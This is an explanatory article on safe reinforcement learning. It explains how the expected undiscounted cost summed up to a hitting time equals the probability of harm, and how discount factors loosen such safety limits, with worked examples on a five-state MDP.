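# Undiscounted cumulative cost and hitting-time termination in safe reinforcement learning

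## What are a cost signal, a safety limit and a hitting time?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by repeatedly picking an action, observing what happens and receiving a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning studies agents that must keep harm within bounds while they pursue reward. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list robotics, autonomous driving and healthcare among its promising uses.

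Some safe reinforcement learning methods define safety as a limit on total cost. The cost signal assigns each step a number that represents harm or risk. These costs are added without discounting, so late ones count as much as early ones, until the hitting time, when the process first enters a state that ends the run. The average total over many runs must not exceed a fixed safety limit. For example, if a robot has to cross a warehouse without hitting anyone, the run ends at the delivery point or at a collision, and nobody knows beforehand how many steps that will take.

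### States, actions and policies

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a table of transition probabilities, where $P(x,a,y)$ is the probability that the next state is $y$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $x$. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the process reached that state. If a fact about the past matters, such as how much fuel a vehicle has burned, the modeller has to include it in the state. Each step also yields a reward $r(x,a)$, which measures progress on the task.

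A policy is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a\mid x)$ of each action in each state. A policy is stationary if this rule does not change with time. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) also defines two wider classes. A Markov policy's rule may differ from one time step to the next, and a history-dependent policy's rule may use everything that has happened so far. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and an episode is one complete run from start to end.

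Transitions and policies can both be random, so the same policy can produce different trajectories on different runs. Researchers therefore compare policies by their expected totals, which are averages over the trajectories each policy can produce, weighted by probability. The value of a state under a policy, written $V(x)$, is the expected total reward from that state onward.

Most methods for computing values rest on one observation. The total from now on equals the reward at this step plus the total from the next step on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes this as $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$, where $G_t$ is the total collected from step $t$ onward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number that shrinks whatever comes later (with $\gamma = 1$ nothing shrinks and the total is a plain sum). Taking the average on both sides gives the Bellman equation:

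$$V(x)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\Big[\,r(x,a)+\gamma\sum_y P(x,a,y)\,V(y)\Big]$$

In words, the value of a state is the reward the agent can expect there, plus the discounted average value of the states that may follow. Each state has one such equation, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out, so for a fixed policy in a small known model, the values can be found by solving simultaneous linear equations. If $r$ is a cost instead of a reward, the same equation gives the expected total cost from each state.

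### A cost signal beside the reward

A cost signal $c(x,a)$ is a non-negative number that the agent receives at each step in addition to the reward. It may be a physical quantity, such as the force of a contact, or an indicator that equals 1 when something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise; *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on motion planning for self-driving cars, allows both. An MDP with a cost signal and a limit $d$ on its expected total is a constrained MDP. The problem is then

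$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(x_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c(x_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

The limit is in the same units as the cost. If $c$ counts collisions, $d = 0.1$ permits an average of one collision per ten episodes. A single episode may exceed the limit, because the constraint applies to the average.

A designer could instead multiply the cost by a penalty weight, subtract it from the reward, and have the agent maximise the result. The agent would then take a risky shortcut if the extra reward outweighed the penalty. In the constrained form, a policy is inadmissible if its expected cost is above $d$, however much reward it earns.

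There are other ways to constrain an agent. Wachi and his co-authors compare seven formulations, including a cap on the cost at every single step and a cap on the probability of ever visiting an unsafe state. They count the limit on expected cumulative cost among the most popular, and they give a reason: the constraint has the same mathematical structure as the value function for reward, so much of the theory built for rewards carries over. (Notation varies a good deal in this literature. Some papers minimise a cost where others maximise a reward, and then have a second, separate "constraint cost" for safety.)

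### Where the sum stops

The formula above leaves out the range of the sum, and three conventions are in common use.

In the first, every episode has the same length. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with learning from recorded data, adds up the costs over a known number of steps without weighting them. For episodes of $N$ steps the constraint is

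$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} c(x_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

In the second, the process never ends, and a discount factor below 1 keeps the sum finite. *SGPC* (2026) is one of many deep reinforcement learning papers with this form:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(x_t,a_t)\Big]\le d,\qquad 0<\gamma<1 .$$

Murphy gives the discount two roles. It keeps the total finite over an infinite horizon, provided the individual numbers are bounded, and it gives more weight to what happens soon. For a reward, this encourages the agent to reach its goal quickly. For a cost, late harm counts less toward the limit than early harm.

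The third convention has a random end. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sum the cost until the process first reaches a terminal state, a state whose first visit ends the episode. If $\tau$ is the step at which that happens, the constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} c(x_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

This sum is the undiscounted total cost. Neither it nor their Bellman equation contains a discount factor $\gamma$. The sum ends at step $\tau-1$ because the agent takes its last action there, and the episode is already over at step $\tau$.

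Suppose the only cost in an episode is a 1 at step 150. If the episode has a fixed length of 100 steps, that cost is not counted. If the episode never ends and costs are discounted by $\gamma = 0.99$ per step, it counts as about 0.22. With a random end time, it counts as 1 if the episode is still running at step 150, and otherwise it never occurs. These conventions can be combined, as in the survey by Wachi et al., which uses both a fixed length and a discount.

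The random end also makes the number of terms in the sum depend on what the agent does. A policy that takes a roundabout route to the exit has longer episodes, and so more steps at which it can incur cost, than a policy that takes a direct route. In the fixed-length and discounted forms, by contrast, the weight on step $t$ is the same for every policy.

One can also write the sum with random end time $\tau$ as an infinite sum. Murphy describes a terminal state as one that leads only back to itself, with zero reward. If the cost there is also zero, continuing the sum past $\tau$ adds nothing. But if a time limit cuts the episode off, which is usually called truncation, the process stops in an ordinary state, from which further costs could still have come.

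### Stopping times and hitting times

The random end $\tau$ must be a stopping time, which means that at every step $t$, the history up to and including step $t$ determines whether $\tau$ has arrived.

The first hitting time of a set of states is the main example. For a set $A$, Omidi and colleagues define it as

$$\tau_A=\min\{t\ge 0 : x_t\in A\},$$

with the value infinity if the process never enters $A$. To know whether the process has hit $A$ by step $t$, one only needs to look at the states so far. The step just before the hit, $\tau_A-1$, is also a random time, but the lecture notes *Chapter 2. The strong Markov property* use it to show how the property can fail: whether that moment has come depends on the state one step later. A driving simulator can end an episode when the car touches the barrier. It cannot in general end the episode one step before the car touches the barrier, however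 desirable that would be, because the next state is still a matter of chance.

In the problems considered here, an episode can end in two kinds of state. The forbidden set $U$ contains the states that count as harm, and the goal set $E$ contains those that complete the task. All other states are non-terminal and form the set $H$. *Safe Dynamic Programming* (2021) makes this split by starting with a terminal set $E$ and its complement, then adding $U$. It calls $H$ the "taboo set", which can mislead newcomers because the agent is allowed to be in $H$. The control literature calls the same kind of task a reach-avoid problem, with $E$ as the reach set and $U$ as the avoid set.

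With two ways to end, the episode stops at whichever comes first, so $\tau$ is the smaller of $\tau_U$ and $\tau_E$. The question of interest is which one it was. The safety function $S(x)$ is the probability, starting from state $x$ under a given policy, that the process hits the forbidden set before the goal set:

$$S(x)=\mathbb{P}_x\big[\tau_U<\tau_E\big].$$

A state $x$ is $p$-safe under a policy if $S(x)\le p$. The same state can be $p$-safe under one policy but not under another.

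### A five-state example

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time*, Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2024) study agents that must maximise expected reward up to $\tau$ while the starting state stays $p$-safe. They test their method on an MDP with five states and two actions. States 1, 2 and 3 are non-terminal, state 4 is forbidden and state 5 is the goal. Every episode starts in state 1, and the limit is $p = 0.5$, so the agent may end up in state 4 in at most half of its episodes.

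| State | Action | Next state (probability) | Reward | One-step risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 (0.9), 3 (0.1) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 (0.1), 3 (0.9) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 (0.8), 5 (0.2) | 2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 (0.2), 5 (0.8) | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 (0.8), 5 (0.2) | 4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 (1.0) | 1 | 0 |

The last column is the cost signal. Mazumdar and colleagues use the one-step risk $\kappa(x,a)$, the probability that the next state is forbidden, which is the sum of the transition probabilities into $U$. In states 2 and 3, action 1 gives a higher reward than action 2 but has a risk of 0.8. Action 2 has no immediate risk in any state. In state 1, both actions have the same reward and immediate risk, but action 1 usually leads to state 2, while action 2 usually leads to state 3, where the largest reward is available.

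In one trajectory, the agent starts in state 1 and takes action 1, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 0, and the process moves to state 2. There the agent takes action 2, with the same reward and cost. This would finish the task four times out of five, but this time the process moves to state 3. The agent then takes action 1, for a reward of 4 and a cost of 0.8, and the process moves to state 4, which is in the forbidden set, so the episode ends. The process hit the forbidden set at step 3 and never reached the goal, so $\tau_U = 3$, $\tau_E = \infty$ and $\tau = 3$. The total reward is $1+1+4 = 6$ and the total cost is $0+0+0.8 = 0.8$. Given those three actions, the probability of this sequence of states is $0.9\times 0.2\times 0.8 = 0.144$.

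If the last move had gone to state 5 instead, the total cost would still have been 0.8, because the signal records the risk the agent took, whatever the outcome. The sum of these risks equals the probability of ending in state 4 only on average over episodes. No episode in this example can last longer than three steps, because state 1 leads only to states 2 and 3, state 2 leads to state 3 or a terminal state, and state 3 always leads to a terminal state.

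An agent that always takes action 2 never enters state 4. To find its expected reward, we apply the Bellman equation with $\gamma = 1$, working backward from the terminal states, which have value 0. State 3 has value 1, state 2 has value $1 + 0.2\times 1 = 1.2$, and state 1 has value $1 + 0.1\times 1.2 + 0.9\times 1 = 2.02$. An agent that always takes action 1 has a higher expected reward, $1 + 0.9\times 2 + 0.1\times 4 = 3.2$, but it ends in state 4 with probability 0.8, above the limit of 0.5. The best policy within the limit chooses randomly between the two actions in state 1.

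## How does a sum of costs come to equal the probability of harm?

In the five-state example, the safety limit is on a probability: at most half of the episodes may end in state 4. Mazumdar and colleagues enforce it as a limit on a sum. If $\tau$ is again the step at which the episode ends, then for every non-terminal starting state $x$,

$$S(x)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\kappa(x_t,a_t)\Big].$$

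The left side is the safety function, and the right side is the expected undiscounted total of the one-step risk. Requiring $S(x)\le p$ is therefore the same as setting the cost limit $d$ to $p$, and the safety problem becomes a constrained MDP.

### Adding up the ways to fail

An episode that ends in $U$ enters it at one particular step. Harm can come at step 1, or at step 2, and so on, and no two of these can happen in the same episode, because the first entry ends it. Their probabilities therefore add up to the probability of harm:

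$$S(x)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\mathbb{P}_x\big[t<\tau,\; x_{t+1}\in U\big].$$

Here $t<\tau$ means that the episode is still running at step $t$. Since $\tau$ is a stopping time, the history up to step $t$ shows whether this is so. If it is, the next state lies in $U$ with probability $\kappa(x_t,a_t)$, by the definition of $\kappa$, and the earlier history makes no difference to that. Hence

$$\mathbb{P}_x\big[t<\tau,\; x_{t+1}\in U\big]=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}\{t<\tau\}\,\kappa(x_t,a_t)\big],$$

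where $\mathbf{1}\{t<\tau\}$ equals 1 while the episode is running and 0 afterwards. Adding these terms over all $t$ gives the identity, because the indicator removes everything from step $\tau$ onward.

The argument holds for both history-dependent and stationary policies. It also holds if some episodes never end, since only episodes that reach $U$ contribute to $S$. But it requires that entering $U$ ends the episode. If the process could leave $U$ and return, one run could enter $U$ at step 3 and again at step 7, and the sum of the risks would be the expected number of entries.

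The formula also fails when the process starts inside $U$. Then $\tau=0$, so the sum has no terms and equals 0, although the harm has already happened. One has to set $S=1$ on $U$ separately.

### Why the expectation cannot go straight inside the sum

For an episode of fixed length $N$, the expected total cost is the sum of the $N$ expected costs. If the episode ends at a random time $\tau$, the expectation can't be moved inside the sum in this way, because $\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\mathbb{E}[\kappa(x_t,a_t)]$ still has a random number of terms and so is not an expected value. Both *Safe Dynamic Programming*, by Rafal Wisniewski and Manuela Bujorianu, and Mazumdar and colleagues warn against this step.

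The indicator avoids the problem by moving the randomness of $\tau$ into the individual terms, so the sum can run over all $t$ from 0 to infinity. No term is negative, so averaging each term and then adding gives the same answer as adding and then averaging. Mazumdar and colleagues instead group the episodes by length, average within each group while counting $\kappa$ as zero after the end, and then collect the terms step by step.

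### A cost of 1 on entry

A simpler cost signal gives the same expected total. The cost is 1 on a step that takes the process into $U$ and 0 on every other step. Entering $U$ ends the episode, so at most one step has cost 1. The total is therefore 1 if the episode ends in $U$ and 0 otherwise. Because the total is always 0 or 1, its expected value equals the probability that it is 1, which is the probability that the episode ends in $U$.

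An observer can log the entry cost directly, but computing the one-step risk requires the transition probabilities or an estimate of them. The two signals can also have different totals in a single run, where the summed risk can even exceed 1. Suppose a process has a 0.1 risk of entering $U$ at every step and has no goal to reach. It eventually enters $U$ with probability 1, after 10 steps on average, so the average summed risk is $10\times 0.1=1$. A run that lasts 30 steps has a summed risk of 3.

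Huh and Yang (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, treat a case in which unsafe states need not be terminal. They want the probability of at least one unsafe visit before the episode ends, but a cost of 1 per visit would count repeat visits. So they multiply the cost by a flag that starts at 1 and drops to 0 after the first unsafe visit. The flag has to be part of the state, because otherwise the cost at each step would depend on the past.

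The probability of success can also be written as an expected sum. *Probabilistic regulation in stochastic hybrid systems subject to safety constraints* treats the probability of reaching a target before a "cemetery" set as an expected total reward, which the controller maximises.

### Counting visits

For a stationary policy on a known model, the identity turns into a short matrix calculation, which *Safe Dynamic Programming* sets out. Let $Q$ be the table of transition probabilities between non-terminal states under the policy $\pi$:

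$$Q(x,y)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,P(x,a,y),\qquad x,y\in H.$$

A row of $Q$ may sum to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that the episode ends at the next step. The power $Q^k$ holds the probabilities of being in each non-terminal state after $k$ steps, with the episode still running. Adding all the powers gives

$$G=I+Q+Q^2+Q^3+\cdots$$

The entry $G(x,y)$ is the expected number of visits to $y$ before the episode ends, starting from $x$ and counting the start itself as a visit. To see why, count 1 for each step at which the process is in $y$. The expected count for step $k$ is the probability of being there, which is $Q^k(x,y)$. In a finite model, $G$ is finite if the process is certain to leave $H$ eventually from every state, a condition that a later section takes up. The usual names for $G$ are the occupation operator and the Green operator. (*Safe Dynamic Programming* prints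 its entries as probabilities conditional on the process having stayed in $H$. The powers of $Q$ contain the joint probability of staying in $H$ and being in $y$, which is how Mazumdar and colleagues write their occupation measure.)

Let $K(x)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\kappa(x,a)$ be the risk per visit to $x$. Then

$$S=GK,\qquad\text{or}\qquad S(x)=\sum_{y\in H}G(x,y)\,K(y).$$

The probability of harm is thus the expected number of visits to each state times the risk per visit, added over the states.

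There is also a form that does not need $G$. From the series, $G=I+QG$, and multiplying by $K$ gives the recursion

$$S=QS+K.$$

From a non-terminal state, the process can enter $U$ at the next step, with probability $K(x)$, move to another non-terminal state and face the risk from there, or enter $E$, which adds no risk. One can also leave out $K$ and require $S(x)$ to be the average of $S$ over the possible next states, with $S=1$ on $U$ and $S=0$ on $E$. This is a Dirichlet problem, in which the boundary values are given and every value inside is an average of its neighbours. Splitting the average into its parts over $H$, $U$ and $E$ recovers $QS+K+0$.

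We can solve the recursion by starting from $S^0=0$ and repeatedly computing $S^{n+1}=QS^n+K$. $S^n(x)$ is the probability of entering $U$ from $x$ within $n$ steps, and it rises toward $S(x)$ as $n$ grows.

The expected total reward $V$ has the same form as the risk. If $R(x)$ is the average reward per visit to $x$, then $V=GR$, and the Bellman equation with $\gamma=1$ becomes $V=QV+R$. The visit counts in $G$ depend only on the policy and the transition probabilities, so the same $G$ can be used to compute both the reward and the risk.

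### The five-state example, worked twice

Take the policy that chooses action 1 in state 1, action 2 in state 2 and action 1 in state 3. With the non-terminal states in the order 1, 2, 3, its transition table and risks are

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.9&0.1\\0&0&0.2\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad K=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The only nonzero entry of $Q^2$ is 0.18, for going from state 1 to state 3 by way of state 2, and $Q^3$ is zero. The visit counts are therefore

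$$G=I+Q+Q^2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9&0.28\\0&1&0.2\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Starting from state 1, the process visits state 3 an average of 0.28 times, and each visit carries a risk of 0.8. The other two states carry no immediate risk, so $S(1)=0.28\times 0.8=0.224$.

The recursion works backward from state 3, where $S(3)=0.8$. State 2 has no immediate risk but leads to state 3 with probability 0.2, so $S(2)=0.2\times 0.8=0.16$. For state 1, $S(1)=0.9\times 0.16+0.1\times 0.8=0.224$, which agrees with the visit count. Adding the probabilities of the two routes to state 4 gives the same total, since the process gets there through states 2 and 3 with probability 0.144 and through state 3 alone with probability 0.08.

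The same check works for the goal, state 5. The process enters it from state 2 with probability 0.8 per visit and from state 3 with probability 0.2 per visit, so the probability of reaching the goal is $0.9\times 0.8+0.28\times 0.2=0.776$. This and the probability of harm add up to 1.

In the same example, leaving out the indicator makes the sum too large. At step 0 the risk is 0. At step 1 every episode is still running, and the average risk is 0.08. At step 2 only 18% of episodes are still running, all of them in state 3 with a risk of 0.8. The correct sum is $0+0.08+0.18\times 0.8=0.224$. Adding the average risks among running episodes without the weight of 0.18 gives 0.88.

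The policy is well within the limit of 0.5. Its rewards per visit are 1, 1 and 4, so its expected reward is $1+0.9+0.28\times 4=3.02$, slightly below the 3.2 from always taking action 1.

The series for $G$ stops early here because no episode lasts longer than three steps. Bujorianu, Wisniewski and Boulougouris (2021), in *Stochastic Safety for Markov Chains*, give an example in which it does not. From their state 1, the process stays put with probability 0.3, moves to state 2 with probability 0.4, and otherwise leaves the region of interest, which ends the task. From state 2 it stays put with probability 0.4, enters the unsafe state with probability 0.1, and otherwise leaves. It can stay in either state for any number of steps, so $G$ has infinitely many terms, but the recursion is only two equations:

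$$S(2)=0.4\,S(2)+0.1,\qquad S(1)=0.3\,S(1)+0.4\,S(2).$$

The solution is $S(2)=1/6$ and $S(1)=2/21$, or about 0.095. Counting expected visits to state 2 gives the same value for $S(1)$. Starting from state 1, the process reaches state 2 with probability $4/7$ and then spends $5/3$ steps there on average, so it makes $4/7 \times 5/3 = 20/21$ expected visits. Each visit carries a risk of 0.1, so the total is $0.1 \times 20/21 = 2/21$.

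### Where p-safety comes from

The requirement $S(x)\le p$ comes from control theory, where the main task at first was to check a given system. *Safe Dynamic Programming* attributes it to Wisniewski, Bujorianu and Sloth (2020), in *p-Safe Analysis of Stochastic Hybrid Processes*. The group's own papers give slightly different starting dates. Mazumdar and colleagues begin their list of work on p-safety with a 2017 conference paper, while Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2021), in *Safety of Stochastic Systems*, trace their studies of p-safety to a 2019 conference paper.

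The 2020 definition is for processes in continuous time, including hybrid ones, which combine smooth motion with sudden random jumps. It takes the controller as given and asks which starting states are safe. A starting state $y$ is p-safe if

$$\mathbb{P}_y\big[\tau_U<\zeta,\;\tau_U<T\big]\le p,$$

where $\zeta$ is the time at which the process leaves its working region, which may mean that it has reached its goal. The time limit $T$ might be the lifetime of the machine or the time until its next task. Wisniewski and Bujorianu later dropped $T$ from the definition, since one can recover it by making the clock part of the state. Bujorianu and colleagues carried p-safety over to Markov chains, where it reduces to linear equations like the two above. *Safe Dynamic Programming* then added actions and policies, and with them the problem of optimising one total while limiting another.

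Wisniewski and colleagues also distinguished two versions of the requirement. A set of starting states is strongly p-safe if every state in it is p-safe, apart from a subset with probability zero. It is weakly p-safe if the probability of starting in the set and then suffering harm is at most $p$. Their example has $p=0.6$ and three groups of starting states, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The probability of harm is 0.1 from the first group and 0.9 from the other two. The first two groups together are weakly p-safe, because the probability of starting in them and then suffering harm is $0.1\times 0.1+0.2\times 0.9=0.19$ (the paper prints 0.181). They pass because only 30% of episodes start in them. Among those episodes, the probability of harm is $0.19/0.3$, or about 0.63, which is above the threshold.

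With a single starting state, as in the five-state example, the two versions are the same. When starting states vary, an ordinary constraint on the average total cost over all episodes limits only the average across starting states, so some of them may have a probability of harm much higher than $p$.

### What the sum means for other costs

The visit-count formula holds for any non-negative cost signal. If $c_\pi(x)$ is the average cost per visit to $x$ under the policy, the expected total cost is $Gc_\pi$. The table shows what this total measures for several choices of signal, with values for the policy worked out above.

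| Cost signal | Expected undiscounted sum | Value from state 1 | Can it exceed 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step risk $\kappa$ | Probability of hitting $U$ before $E$ | 0.224 | No |
| 1 on entry to $U$, which ends the episode | The same probability | 0.224 | No |
| 1 at each unsafe visit, with the episode continuing | Expected number of violations | Does not apply | Yes |
| 1 at each step in state 2 or 3 | Expected time in those states | 1.18 | Yes |
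| 1,000 on entry to state 4 | Expected damage | 224 | Yes |

Only the first two rows are always probabilities. Two policies can have the same expected number of violations but different probabilities of causing any. Suppose one policy causes one violation in every episode, and another causes ten violations in one episode out of ten and none in the rest. Both have an expected total of 1 per episode, but the probability of any violation is 1 under the first policy and 0.1 under the second.

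The expected number of violations is never smaller than the probability of at least one violation, because every episode with a violation adds at least 1 to the count. A limit of 0.5 on the expected number therefore keeps the probability at or below 0.5, but it also rules out the second policy, which a limit of 0.5 on the probability would allow. A limit of 1 or more on the expected number does not limit the probability, since a policy that causes exactly one violation in every episode can meet it.

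Expected time in danger can also differ from the probability of entering danger. If states 2 and 3 count as dangerous, an episode under the example policy spends 1.18 steps in danger on average, although the probability of entering danger is 1. For state 3 alone, the expected time is 0.28 steps, which equals the probability of visiting state 3 only because no episode visits it twice.

For expected damage, the cost on entry depends on which forbidden state the process enters. If every forbidden state does the same damage, the expected total is the probability of harm multiplied by that damage. Wisniewski and colleagues define risk as this product when they explain how engineers choose $p$. If the damages differ, the sum no longer determines the probability. A 50% chance of losing 200 and a 1% chance of losing 10,000 both give an expected damage of 100. Rescaling the costs so that the worst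 outcome counts as 1 keeps the total at or below 1 but does not make it the probability of harm.

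## What does a discount factor do to a safety limit?

The summed one-step risk equals the probability of harm only if the sum is undiscounted, but many deep reinforcement learning methods multiply the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ often 0.99. The safety limit then applies to the discounted sum, and the difference between that sum and the probability of harm grows with the length of the episode.

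### Late harm counts for less

Let the process pay a cost of 1 when it hits the forbidden set, and let that end the episode. With a discount, harm at step $\tau$ adds $\gamma^\tau$ to the total instead of 1, so the constraint becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\gamma^{\tau_U}\,\mathbf{1}\{\tau_U<\tau_E\}\big]\le d .$$

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) compare this quantity with the undiscounted one in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, using a variant of the entry cost from the previous section. They add a state to which the process moves after any terminal state, and put the cost of 1 on the move out of an "error state", their term for a forbidden state. The cost therefore falls at step $\tau$ itself, and the sum is correct even when the process starts in an error state. They call the version with $\gamma<1$ the discounted risk and point out that it never exceeds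 the true risk.

The table shows how much one certain harm adds to the total.

| Step of the harm | $\gamma=0.9$ | $\gamma=0.99$ | $\gamma=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.904 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.366 | 0.905 |
| 299 | about 0 | 0.0495 | 0.741 |
| 1,000 | about 0 | 0.00004 | 0.368 |

With $\gamma=0.99$, a policy that causes harm in every episode, always at step 299, meets a limit of 0.05 on the discounted total. A policy that causes harm in one episode out of five, always at step 10, has a discounted total of 0.18 and fails the same limit. Discounting therefore makes the first policy appear safer, although it causes harm five times as often.

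A discount factor can also make waiting appear safer than it is. Suppose a robot has to cross a lane where it will be hit with probability 0.2, however long it waits. The discounted total is 0.198 if it crosses at once and 0.072 if it stands still for 100 steps first. Under a limit of 0.1, the robot may cross only after the wait, although the probability of a collision is the same.

### The five-state example with a discount

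The best policy that Mazumdar and colleagues compute for their example takes action 1 in state 1 with probability 0.461 and action 2 otherwise. It then takes action 2 in state 2 and action 1 in state 3. From state 1 the process moves to state 3 with probability 0.53125 and to state 2 with probability 0.46875, so the true risk is

$$0.53125\times 0.8+0.46875\times 0.2\times 0.8=0.425+0.075=0.5,$$

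exactly the limit. If we weight the one-step risk by $\gamma^t$ with $\gamma=0.9$, the first term belongs to step 1 and the second to step 2, and the total falls to

$$0.9\times 0.425+0.81\times 0.075=0.443 .$$

This leaves some of the limit unused, and a policy that maximises reward will use it. The best policy under a discounted limit of 0.5 takes action 1 in state 1 with probability only 0.341, so it more often reaches state 3 directly. Its expected reward rises from 3.97 to 4.18, and its true risk is 0.56.

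These figures depend on which step the cost is assigned to. The one-step risk is assigned to the action that leads into the forbidden set, one step before arrival, so its weight is $\gamma^{\tau-1}$. If the cost is instead assigned on arrival, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's construction, the weight is $\gamma^\tau$. The first policy then has a discounted total of 0.399, and the limit of 0.5 allows a true risk of 0.62. With $\gamma=0.99$, the choice of convention changes the total by only 1%.

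### A discount is a random exit

There is another way to read $\gamma$, in which nothing is weighted at all. Take the original process and add a harmless exit: after each move, if the episode is still running, it ends with probability $1-\gamma$, whatever the state and the action. To be running at step $t$, the episode must survive $t$ of these draws, which has probability $\gamma^t$. If $\tilde\tau$ is the new end of the episode and $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}$ the average over the new process, then

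$$\tilde{\mathbb{E}}_x\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tilde\tau-1}c(x_t,a_t)\Big]=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}\{t<\tau\}\,c(x_t,a_t)\big]=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t c(x_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The left side is an undiscounted sum, and the right side is the discounted sum in the original process. Shwartz (2021) states in *Death and Discounting* that a decision process with discounted cost is equivalent to one with a finite, random duration.

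In matrix form, the exit replaces $Q$ with $\gamma Q$ and leaves the risk per visit $K$ unchanged, so the discounted risk $S_\gamma$ satisfies $S_\gamma=\gamma Q S_\gamma+K$. The 0.443 above is therefore a probability, but in a process where a tenth of the episodes still running exit after every move. (If the draw comes before the move instead, an episode must also survive that draw to enter the forbidden set, which gives the 0.399.) For safety, the exit acts as an extra goal state that the agent can reach from anywhere, whatever it does.

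How much harm this hides depends on how long the real process would have gone on. Consider a machine with a risk of 0.001 at every step and no goal to reach. Sooner or later it fails with probability 1. With $\gamma=0.99$ its discounted risk is

$$\frac{0.001}{1-0.99\times 0.999}=0.091,$$

because about ten episodes in eleven leave through the exit first.

In some systems the exit is real. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, give the example of reliability, where discounting models systems whose lifetimes follow a geometric distribution, the distribution the exit produces. They also give reasons for discounting in economics, where $\gamma$ reflects the return that money could earn elsewhere, and in the control of communication networks, where it may stand for a loose principle that later events matter less. Neither of these reasons justifies counting a later injury as a fraction of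 an earlier one.

The exit describes a real task only if three conditions hold. The chance of stopping must be the same at every step, in every state and under every action. Stopping must be harmless. And $\gamma$ must match the actual stopping rate, so a $\gamma$ of 0.99 requires a task that would stop after about 100 steps on average if nothing else ended it. A recommendation system whose users may close the page at any moment could come close to meeting these conditions. The warehouse robot does not meet them, since its run ends at the delivery point or in a collision. A machine with a geometric lifetime also fails to meet them if its breakdown is the harm that the limit is meant to prevent.

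If a real exit exists but its probability varies, the modeller can add it to the transition table as another harmless terminal state and leave the sum undiscounted. The chance of cancellation can then differ between a busy aisle and an empty one. If the probability varies only with time, the modeller could instead use a discount that changes from step to step, but the theory becomes harder. Carmon and Shwartz, in *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting*, prove for one class of such discounts that some optimal policy stops changing after a certain step. They find that, in general, no optimal policy of this form exists outside that class.

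### Converting an episode limit into a discounted one

Designers usually state a limit in undiscounted terms, such as 25 violations per episode, even if the algorithm works with discounted costs. They then need to convert one into the other. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, do this for simulated robots that collect bonuses among obstacles. Each dangerous action costs 1, and at most a fraction $d_{\text{rate}}$ of the actions in an episode of $N$ steps may be dangerous. Their discounted limit is

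$$d=\frac{d_{\text{rate}}\,(1-\gamma^N)}{1-\gamma}.$$

The limit is $d_{\text{rate}}$ multiplied by the sum of the weights $1,\gamma,\gamma^2,\dots$ over the episode. With a rate of 10%, $\gamma=0.99$ and $N=1{,}000$, the limit is 10. Ma and colleagues state that the formula assumes costs occur uniformly over time.

Under that assumption, the formula converts 25 unit costs in 1,000 steps, a rate of 2.5%, into a discounted limit of 2.5.

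| When the 25 costs occur | Discounted sum | Within the limit of 2.5? |
|---|---|---|
| In the first 25 steps | 22.2 | No |
| One in every 40 steps | 2.0 to 3.0, depending on where in each 40 they fall | Sometimes |
| In the last 25 steps | 0.0012 | Yes |

All three cases have the same undiscounted cost. The number of violations the converted limit permits also depends on when they occur. It permits two if they come at the start of the episode, one per step, but 633 if they come at the end, because a robot that violates the constraint at every step from step 367 onward has a discounted sum just under 2.5.

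Ma and colleagues reduce this danger by applying the limit during training from each state in the stored experience, not just from the start of the episode. A cluster of late costs then counts at almost full weight once the robot is near it. An algorithm that checks only the discounted sum from the starting state lacks this protection.

An episode that ends at a hitting time has no fixed $N$ to put into the formula. For a limit $p$ on the probability of harm, the correct conversion would multiply $p$ by the average weight of the harm when it occurs, which depends on the policy. In the five-state example with $\gamma=0.9$, the average weight is $0.443/0.5=0.886$ for the best policy. The previous section's policy with a true risk of 0.224 has a discounted risk of 0.189 and an average weight of 0.842, so no single factor converts the limit for both policies.

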